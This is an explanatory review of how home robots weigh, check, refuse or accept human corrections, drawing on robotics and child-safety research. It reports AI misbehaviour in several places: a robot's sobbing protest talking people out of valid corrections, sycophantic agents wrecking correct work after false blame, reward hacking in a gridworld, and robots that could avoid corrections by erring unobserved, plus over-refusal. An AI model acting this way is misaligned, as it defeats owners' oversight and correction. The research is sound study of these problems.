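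Other comparisons were inconclusive. In the second set, GAVA's cost was 0.21 lower than that of a version that had the same prior knowledge and could ask but not look. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher, so it is unclear whether looking helps a robot that already chooses well when to ask. When speakers always answered truthfully, GAVA without the prior tied exactly with a simple rule to look whenever looking had a lower cost than asking. In one set of trials, it also took about as many actions and questions as a robot that accepted everything it was told. Half of the corrections were false, but accepting one only meant a wasted trip to the wrong cabinet, and every method completed every task.

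These tests involved no people, camera or physical robot. The software received each claim in a standard form, and opening a cabinet gave it a complete list of the contents. A real camera can miss a saltshaker behind a plate. If the camera detects a saltshaker 80% of the time when one is there, and the owner was equally likely to be right or wrong before the robot looked, then there is still a one-in-six chance that the owner is right after the robot sees no saltshaker, but GAVA as tested would set that chance to zero.

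### When a robot may decline

An instruction can be a bad idea even if every fact in it is true. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Priority and timing:** it can do it right now.
- **Social role:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
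- **Permissibility:** doing it breaks no moral or social rule.

Nobody is likely to object to a robot that declines because it has no free hand. The last two conditions are more contentious, and Briggs and Scheutz wrote them as a logical rule:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no permission to leave the goal undone. A supervisor can create this obligation for ordinary goals, but only an administrator can create it for certain others. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone if pursuing it might harm anyone, including the robot.

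In one demonstration, a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall, stood near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the software treated that promise as an exception to its rule about edges. When the person gave the order again, the robot walked off the table and the person caught it.

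When a robot explains why it is refusing, the person knows what to fix. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that "no" is usually the first step in clearing up a misunderstanding. But when a person promised to catch the Nao, it believed them without checking, and the 2017 article calls the robot "credulous" because a malicious person could have let it fall.

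Asking a question isn't always a safe middle course. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that when a robot asks for details of an improper request instead of rejecting it, the question itself can be a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, includes a cost for this kind of question for a different reason, which is that a person who insists may talk the robot into it. The method gives carrying out an unsafe instruction a loss of 20, a needless question 1, and a question about an unsafe instruction 2. If an instruction is either fine or unsafe, the robot should act only when

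$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that it is fine. That works out at $p > 18/19$, or about 95%. In tests on written instructions, the method carried out none of the 142 unsafe ones. Derner's tests didn't involve corrections during a task.

A robot also needs a way to decline a correction. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) notes that a VLA can refuse only by keeping still. Other software therefore has to check each correction before it reaches the VLA.

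### Robots that agree too easily

The language models that interpret corrections tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement. In its tests, adding plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks lowered software agents' scores by as much as 46.7%. A general instruction to watch for bad advice helped only partly.

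Corrections are particularly risky because they usually contain an accusation. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had software agents finish a job correctly, then blamed them for a fault they hadn't caused. The agents had records that supported their work but could not settle the question themselves. The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs, and the stronger ones often did so after finding the evidence in their favour. A robot could similarly rewrite a working routine if its owner says "You left the fridge open again" when a child did it.

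Mao and colleagues also tried blocking any deletion or reversal until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. With two of the models, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. All the accusations in the test were false, so the results don't show how often the block would delay a justified correction. For a home robot, the method would suit requests to delete a safety rule, where a second confirmation is a small inconvenience.

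Research on sycophancy in robots is at an early stage. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a 2026 review, found 23 relevant studies and treats the problem as an emerging threat. There is more evidence that models controlling robots act when they should hold back. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as fetching an object that wasn't there. The best model held back on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, held back on 16.5%. Better prompts raised the Gemini model's score to 93.6%. A high score doesn't show good judgment, though, because a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

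*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) compared how seven leading models responded to five harmful requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when users asked for written instructions, but only 18 to 25% of the time when the models controlled a simulated robot. In 612 trials on a real two-armed robot, where six of the models set the gripper's position, they refused 18% of the time.

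Sun and colleagues found that the models most often failed to recognise the object. In other cases they named it correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In the 174 real-robot runs where a model went along with the burner request, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. Eagerness to please therefore doesn't explain all of these failures. A model that misses the danger needs to get better at recognising it, and making the model more willing to disagree would not help much.

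### Who is speaking, and who else has a say

Briggs and colleagues give examples of robots that ignore the speaker's role. One follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked. Another leaves the common room of a care home, where it was on duty, to help a single resident. *CATWAY* handles the first case by classifying any order from an unauthorised person as unsafe. The coffee arm could use the two levels in Briggs and Scheutz's rule, so that a guest could ask for coffee but only the owner could cancel the rule about the laptop.

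Roles don't help when two people with equal authority have different preferences. Neither is mistaken, so GAVA has no probability to estimate. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly assumed a single user. It applies gradual argumentation, which scores the reasons for and against each option. *COMMET* (2025) covers everyday conflicts that a home robot has to resolve, including a second person trying to command it while it is busy.

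*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social skills, sets a standard for such cases. The robot should name the people affected or the rule at stake, and propose a compromise, an order for taking turns, or a refusal. It fails if it simply carries out one side's request. In one scene, a person asks for scissors, someone else picks up the only pair, and the robot points out that the first person had asked for them.

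Conflicts can also arise long after people speak, when robots reuse or share what they were told. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), the humanoid ARMAR-6 reuses stored corrections without verifying them. The survey recommends labeling anything robots share about people with its source, scope, uncertainty and period of validity. A guest's instruction, "Leave the cups on the floor, we're having a picnic," could then expire that evening.

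### Is a robot that can refuse harder to correct?

A robot may reject a correction it needs, because the error being corrected can also make the correction look wrong. Suppose an owner correctly tells a robot that the salt is in the fridge, but the robot, using data from other homes, estimates a 2% chance of that. If a mistake carries a loss of 6, rejecting the owner's statement has an expected loss of only 0.12, so GAVA would reject it without opening the fridge.

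Part of the trouble is that GAVA's tests paired every true claim with a false one, so the fact that somebody had made a claim was no evidence for it. Real owners are usually right about their own kitchens. If this owner would say "fridge" 95% of the time when the salt is there, and 1% of the time when it isn't, the statement raises the chance from 2% to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.66$$

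and looking becomes the best choice. A robot could learn such figures for each speaker, much as children come to trust some people's word more than others'.

Refusals can also influence people whose corrections are valid. In an experiment in the 2017 article, adults told a Nao to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had just built. When it obeyed without complaint, all of them had it knock down that tower. When it protested that it had worked hard on the tower, and finally knelt and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. The protest contained no information about safety, and a robot that argued this persuasively against a valid correction would often get people to withdraw it.

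IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* answers the general worry about robots refusing orders by arguing that nobody could realistically build robots that obey every person they meet. That is a good argument for ignoring pranksters, but it doesn't help an owner whose robot won't obey.

A robot can check a correction without refusing it. If the owner says the salt is in the fridge, opening the fridge first delays the correction by only a few seconds, and the owner can watch the robot find the salt. The check has to be reliable, because a robot that overlooks the salt will reject a true statement. Giving a robot an easy way to end a search can also make it give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) reports this problem in robots that search for objects, when designers simply add "not found" to the list of possible actions.

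The stronger safeguard is to treat requests to stop differently from requests to do more. GAVA's formulas show why, if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose that the owner is right 90% of the time, that a needless delay costs 0.5 and that an injury costs 10:

| | "Stop!" | "Go faster" |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying if the owner is wrong | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cost of ignoring the owner if they are right | 10 | 0.5 |
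| Expected loss from obeying | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Expected loss from ignoring | 9.00 | 0.45 |
| Cost of asking | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost of looking | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best response | Obey at once | Look first |

If the speaker were unreliable enough, the formula would also favour looking before stopping, but it ignores what the arm does while the robot looks. An arm that keeps moving while its software checks for a child may hit the child. The robot should therefore stop for anyone, including guests and children, and investigate afterwards. A prankster could annoy the household by stopping the robot, but could not make it move in a harmful way. The owner can also still interrupt a robot that is confident but wrong, which answers the most serious part of the objection.

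Designers would have to sort requests by their effect, not their wording. For example, "Stop slowing down near the stairs" contains the word "stop" but is a request for more speed. Stopping can be dangerous if the robot is helping somebody out of a bath, so "stop" has to mean moving to a safe hold. Designers would also have to treat a lasting ban differently from a halt. If any visitor could permanently ban the robot from the kitchen, it would soon be useless, so it should obey for the moment and ask the owner before storing the rule.

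### Mistakes that nobody sees

Even an owner whose corrections are always right can correct only the mistakes they notice. They may be in another room when the robot arm carries coffee over the laptop, and they may not see that it is gripping a glass almost hard enough to break the glass.

When a robot fails to act on a wrong correction, an owner who sees only the result might conclude that it recognized the mistake. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight VLAs instructions that made no sense in the scene, for instance because the object was missing. Success rates on the original task fell by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points, as they would have if the robots had noticed the problem and declined. But recordings of their movements showed that the arms often kept heading for the original target and failed later. Similarly, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that closed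 its gripper on empty air where a bottle of salad dressing used to stand.

Correction can make this harder to detect, because it removes the visible mistakes first. Suppose a robot makes two kinds of mistake, each ten times a month, and the owner notices and complains about nine of the first kind and one of the second. Once the robot learns to avoid the first kind, complaints fall by 90%, but mistakes fall only by half.

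The robot should show its owner randomly chosen recordings of ordinary trips as well as the near misses recorded by a safety filter, because the filter can't record mistakes it doesn't recognise. Makers should also be careful about rewarding a robot for receiving fewer corrections, because it could earn that reward either by making fewer mistakes or by making them when nobody is in the room to correct it.

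## Do robots learn safe behaviour from being told, as children do?

Some researchers have used child-rearing as a model for teaching robots. Liu and colleagues developed OLAF, which trains a robot's network on typed corrections. They introduce it by comparing the robot to a child who spills water and then hears, "please try to keep your cup upright". In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) base a whole training method on how people raise children. Parents also have to deal with mistakes that nobody sees, such as when a child climbs onto the kitchen counter while they are in another room.

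Research only partly supports the comparison's assumption that children behave safely because somebody has told them how. Robots also lack some of what makes telling work for children.

### Parenting as a training method

Frye and Feige's learner was a simulated agent moving around a grid. Their method has four parts, each with a counterpart in family life:

- Guidance: in unfamiliar surroundings, the agent stops and shows its human "parent" two possible actions. The parent picks one or rejects both, much as people redirect a toddler.
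- Preferences: elsewhere, the agent records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent later says which of two clips was better, as people do with older children.
- Obedience: the software trains the policy to predict the parent's choices, so the agent doesn't try forbidden actions to see whether they pay.
- Maturation: the clips get longer as the agent improves. The parent can then approve a move that pays off only later, even one they would not have thought of.

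The agent asks for guidance with probability $p^f$, where $f$ is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. If $p$ is 0.5, it always asks the first time, then asks half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. If $p$ is 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten questions.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. These are averages over 1,000 runs:

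| Method | Falls before it learned the best route | Questions to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error with rewards | 2,300 | None |
| Preferences and obedience, without guidance | 47 | 51 |
| With guidance, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 31 |
| With guidance, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 |

The most cautious agent asked about as many questions as the agent without guidance, but it asked them before it moved. In another grid, the parent penalised a shortcut during training and was absent afterwards. The agent never took the shortcut in 100 trials, although it ran into a wall in four of them.

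The results support close supervision early in training, but the "parent" in these experiments was a program that always answered perfectly and only chose between options. The experiments therefore did not test whether a learner becomes safer when somebody explains a danger in words.

### A toddler at the top of a slope

Real children are less obedient than Frye and Feige's agent, sometimes for good reason. *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) tested 24 infants aged 18 months on an adjustable carpeted slope. The researchers first used about 30 trials per child to find the steepest slope that the child could usually walk down. This limit ranged from 12 to 40 degrees, so one child could easily walk down a slope that was impossible for another.

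The mother then sat at the bottom and either encouraged her child to walk down or warned against it, using whatever words, gestures and expressions came naturally. An experimenter walked alongside to catch the child. On slopes at the limit of their ability, the infants tried to walk in 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and in 27% when they warned them. On clearly safe or clearly dangerous slopes, the advice made no significant difference.

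The infants did notice the warnings, since they hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after one, compared with 4 seconds after encouragement. They sometimes probed the slope with a foot before deciding. But none of them obeyed at every steepness. They weighed their mothers' advice against what they could see and feel, which is closer to how GAVA checks a claim than to simple obedience. The sample was small, and another 22 infants dropped out, mostly because they became fussy or didn't finish.

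This way of using advice is safe only if the child can judge the danger. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) tested 30 infants at the edge of a platform with an adjustable drop. Experienced crawlers aged 12 months and experienced walkers aged 18 months rarely went over a dangerous edge, even when their mothers urged them to come. Ten other 12-month-olds, who had been walking for only about six weeks, walked off a 90-centimetre drop in 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and in 30% when their mothers told them not to. At a drop 6 centimetres beyond their ability, they walked off in 64% of trials despite the warning.

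The new walkers, who most needed the warning, made the poorest use of it. Karasik and colleagues suggest that they didn't realise they didn't know what to do. Experienced walkers did realise this, even when their abilities suddenly changed. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes treated shallow slopes they could normally manage as uncertain, and began to follow their mothers' advice on them.

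A robot running a frozen policy is more like children who have just learned to walk. When Kwon and colleagues moved their robot's base, the robot kept reaching in much the same way and missing. Jeong and colleagues' software partly compensates for this by predicting, before the robot moves, whether a new instruction will help, but only in familiar surroundings.

### Knowing what hurts

By 18 months, the infants in the slope study had been walking for nearly six months on average and had presumably each fallen many times. A robot's designers can treat high force or heat readings as bad, but those readings cover only the kinds of harm the designers thought to include, and a robot arm that spills coffee into a laptop is not harmed itself.

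Robots can use a language model's knowledge in place of much of this experience. A model can link spilled coffee to a ruined keyboard without any experience of spills, which a toddler cannot do. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, leading models usually picked the most likely injury from a written description but did much worse with video. Toddlers, by contrast, could not have explained why a 50-degree slope is dangerous, yet they tried to walk down it in only 6% of trials.

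Children also find safer ways to do what they are asked. At the drop-offs, mothers said things like "come on" and never suggested another way down, but in nearly half of all trials the 18-month-olds sat and scooted or backed down feet first. They treated "come on" as a request to get to the bottom, not as an order to walk. Current robots can do something similar if their planner can choose among several ways to reach the goal. A policy that has learned only one way to carry a cup can't switch to a safer one, however well the rest of the software identifies the danger.

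### Faces, voices and the word "no"

A mother can warn her child with her face as well as with words. In a 1985 experiment, 12-month-olds crawled up to a "visual cliff", an apparent 30-centimetre drop covered with safety glass. When their mothers looked happy, 74% crossed, and when their mothers looked afraid, none did.

Later research suggests this is less clear. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues cite a similar study in which 63% of infants avoided the drop even though their mothers' expressions were positive. Karasik and colleagues point out that 11 of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face had moved out over the edge before they turned back, and would have fallen without the glass. Karasik and colleagues also cite evidence that the mother's voice is especially important.

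Infants can still learn a lot from faces and voices in a short time. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* describes an experiment in which infants watched videos of an adult reacting to objects. Twelve-month-olds later avoided an object if the adult had reacted negatively to it, but 10-month-olds didn't.

Most robots that learn from corrections receive no information about the speaker's tone of voice. Typed corrections have no tone, and a speech recogniser that outputs only text produces the same word whether the owner murmurs "careful" or screams it. A model that processes sound directly could use the tone, but it would still have to identify what had upset the owner.

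*Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2018) shows how hard it can be to teach a robot safe behaviour by telling it. The researchers asked ten people to teach an iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, the names of shapes printed on boxes, and to imagine that it was two years old. The software randomly assigned the robot likes and dislikes, so it smiled and reached for some boxes, and frowned and turned away from others. Each teacher held five sessions of about five minutes. In the first three, some boxes were forbidden, and the teacher had to push the robot's arm back if it reached for one. The push made the robot frown.

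After each session, the software took the most emphasised word from each of the teacher's sentences. It stored the word with a record of what the robot had been doing and whether its mood setting was positive or negative. In later sessions, the robot said the word whose record best matched its current state. If "no" came with a push and a frown, the robot should have learned to say "no" when its mood was negative. This follows a theory that toddlers learn "no" from their parents' prohibitions.

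Judges rated about 30% of the robot's uses of negative words as appropriate, compared with 65 to 70% in a companion experiment without forbidden boxes. The timing of the teachers' prohibitions probably explains much of the difference. Teachers said "no" while holding back the robot's arm in only 18% of cases. In 46% they didn't hold it back at all, and in 12% they spoke before they touched it. The robot was therefore often in a good mood, reaching for a box it "liked", when it heard "no", and the software linked the word to that mood. In the companion experiment, teachers mostly used negative words to comment on a frown they could already see, as in "No, you don't like it."

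The result is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. It also concerns when the robot said "no", not whether it obeyed. But the problem would affect any robot that learns by linking words to what is happening when it hears them. People tend to say "no" just before something goes wrong, when the robot's measurements may still look fine. A language model avoids part of the problem because it has already learned the meaning of "no" from text, though it still has to work out which action the speaker wants to prevent.

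### Whose warning counts

Infants don't treat all adults as equally reliable. Werchan and Amso (2021) cite evidence that infants play more readily with a new toy if an expert presents it. Even at eight months, they can track how well an adult's gaze predicts what will happen next. According to *Hold on Tight! Linking Emotions and Actions in the Infant Brain*, 12-month-olds in new situations take cues from the faces and voices of the adults who seem most knowledgeable.

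Most robots that accept corrections don't record whose past corrections were right. A robot that did would need to track each person's reliability separately for each topic, since the same person may be reliable about where the salt is but wrong about how fast the robot can safely turn.

### Does it help to give a reason?

Parents of young children often teach a rule without explaining it. In *Parents teaching young children home safety rules*, Morrongiello, Widdifield and colleagues (2014) asked 58 parents about their rules for children aged two to three and a half. With the younger children, parents emphasised the rule more than the reason for it. About half of the rules banned an activity completely. The others allowed it in certain circumstances, which a child has to recognise to follow the rule.

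By the age of eight, children can discuss why an activity is dangerous. In *Mother–Child Conversations About Safety* (O'Neal and Plumert, 2014), 63 mothers and their 8- or 10-year-old children looked at photographs of a child doing risky things, such as reaching over a hot stove, and each pair had to agree on how safe the activity was. Mothers pointed to a dangerous feature of the scene, such as the red burner, more often than they talked about what might happen, as in "his sleeve could catch on fire". The researchers had expected the opposite. They interpret the result as an effort by mothers to help children connect what they can see with what could go wrong.

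FLEX extends a remark about one laptop to all electronics, much as a child generalises from a parent's explanation, except that FLEX's language model supplies the reason. The owner would have to explain an unusual danger, as a parent does.

The evidence that giving children reasons makes them behave more safely is indirect. O'Neal and Plumert cite a 1967 study by Hoffman and Saltzstein of children aged about 12 or 13. Those whose parents stressed the consequences of bad behaviour scored higher on several measures of moral development than those whose parents relied on power or withdrew affection. But the study did not measure physical safety, and it compared families that may have differed in other ways. In O'Neal and Plumert's data, children who more often explained why an activity was not dangerous, for example because the fall would be short, had needed medical attention for more injuries.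 They may have been injured because they played down danger, or they may have learned from past injuries that most falls aren't serious.

Children also generalise less readily than the spilled-water example suggests. Karasik and colleagues' new walkers had crawled for an average of about three and a half months before the test, not significantly less than the experienced crawlers of the same age. The crawlers knew not to go over a high edge, but the new walkers stepped off it. What infants learn about edges while crawling doesn't seem to protect them once they walk. For familiar dangers that have names, a language model can probably generalise from one case better than a one-year-old can. But the robot may have the same trouble as the new walkers when its way of moving changes, for instance after its maker replaces the gripper.

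### Rules that children can recite

A child can know a safety rule and still get hurt. Parenting SA, a South Australian government advice service, tells parents to hold on to young children near roads and warns that children may be able to repeat the rules for crossing but "don't really understand, no matter how many times you tell them."

Knowing the rules at home may not protect children much either. When four- to six-year-olds played a game about home safety, they recalled only about half of their parents' rules unprompted. How well they followed the rules and how closely their parents supervised them predicted how often they were injured, but the number of rules they knew did not. Parents may misread why children break rules. The parents Morrongiello, Widdifield and colleagues questioned assumed that a child who broke a rule had not understood it.

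Relying on teaching may even be dangerous. Morrongiello found that emphasizing teaching and rules never lowered toddlers' risk of injury at home and often raised it, while supervision and changes to the home reduced it. *Preventing Unintentional Injuries to Young Children in the Home*, a review of research on children under six, reaches a similar conclusion. This is probably because parents who trust a rule too early stop watching or leave the medicine cabinet unlocked. Neither finding implies that a spoken rule is harmful in itself.

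Some robots have a similar gap between what they can say and what they do. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, language models refused harmful requests in writing but carried them out with a robot arm. A robot that can recite its rule about drinks and electronics may therefore still carry coffee over the laptop.

Parents protect children by teaching them, changing the home and supervising them, and a robot's owner can do the same. The owner can teach the robot by correcting it verbally, change the home by moving the laptop, and supervise the robot by watching its arm. A safety filter is roughly like changing the home, because it works whether or not the policy has learned anything. The research on children gives an owner good reason to keep up both the changes to the home and the supervision after one successful correction.

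Parents eventually have to rely more on teaching. In *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home*, parents of children under five said they relied first on supervision and safety equipment with babies, then moved toward teaching as the children grew, partly because a child can apply a lesson in other places. Parents can judge roughly from a child's age when to start. A robot has no comparable sign of maturity, and a year of service is little evidence of it if the robot's policy hasn't changed. Before relying on teaching, its owner would need to see it pass tests of the particular danger, including tests in which nobody appears to be watching.

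### Motives of one's own

A toddler who hears "don't touch" may understand and still want the toy. Toddlers generally find it easier to leave a forbidden toy alone than to keep doing a dull job such as tidying up, but in both cases what the child wants affects whether they obey. A robot trained only to copy recorded movements doesn't want to take the short path over the laptop. If it disobeys, the correction probably didn't reach the part of the system that moves the arm. The parents' assumption that disobedience means a failure to understand is therefore closer to the truth for this kind of robot than for a child.

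Reinforcement learning can give a robot something more like a motive, sometimes one nobody intended. In one of Frye and Feige's grids, an agent has to water plants, and a program rewards it for each plant that looks green. Stepping into a bucket of water makes the whole garden look green to the agent, so a reward-seeking agent would stand in the bucket and leave the plants dry.

An agent can learn the wrong reward even from accurate human feedback. Suppose it gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for doing permanent damage on the way. A quick route takes five steps and does the damage, for a total of 0, while a safe route takes seven steps and earns 1. If every step also loses 1 point, the quick route scores −5 and the safe one −6, so an agent that maximises its score will do the damage. A person's choices between clips of equal length fit both scoring systems equally well, because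 the step penalty lowers both clips' scores by the same amount. Frye and Feige avoid this problem by training the policy directly on human choices, without turning them into a reward.

People also use praise to tell a learner what they want. Frye and Feige cite experiments on this by Mark Ho and colleagues, published as *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication not reinforcements*. A child who hears "good" with each step toward a table would understand that the table is where to go. A robot that tries to collect as many "goods" as possible might instead step back and forth forever, because each step forward earns another one. A language model is more likely to understand the praise as a message, but only if the designers send it the owner's words and not just a number.

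### One lesson for many robots

Each child has to learn about edges individually, and partly relearn them after starting to walk. But once one robot has learned to stop lowering a box when it touches the shelf, its maker can copy what it learned to thousands of others. Frye and Feige imagine a manufacturer that "parents" household robots in many real and simulated homes before selling them, so that customers have much less to teach. In their gridworld experiments, agents that had learned in 20 or 40 other layouts needed fewer questions in ten new ones.

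Robots have other advantages as learners. A simulated agent can fall into the water thousands of times without harm. A robot can also store a correction word for word, while the children in the safety game forgot half of the rules. Its maker can test it on the same danger hundreds of times. Doing this with a child would be cruel and probably useless, because the child would soon work out what was being tested.

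However, copying spreads mistakes as easily as good lessons, and a lesson that is right for one robot may be wrong for another. The steepest slope one toddler could walk down was more than three times as steep as another's. Likewise, a speed limit for carrying coffee might be safe for the arm that learned it but too high for another arm of the same model with a worn gripper.
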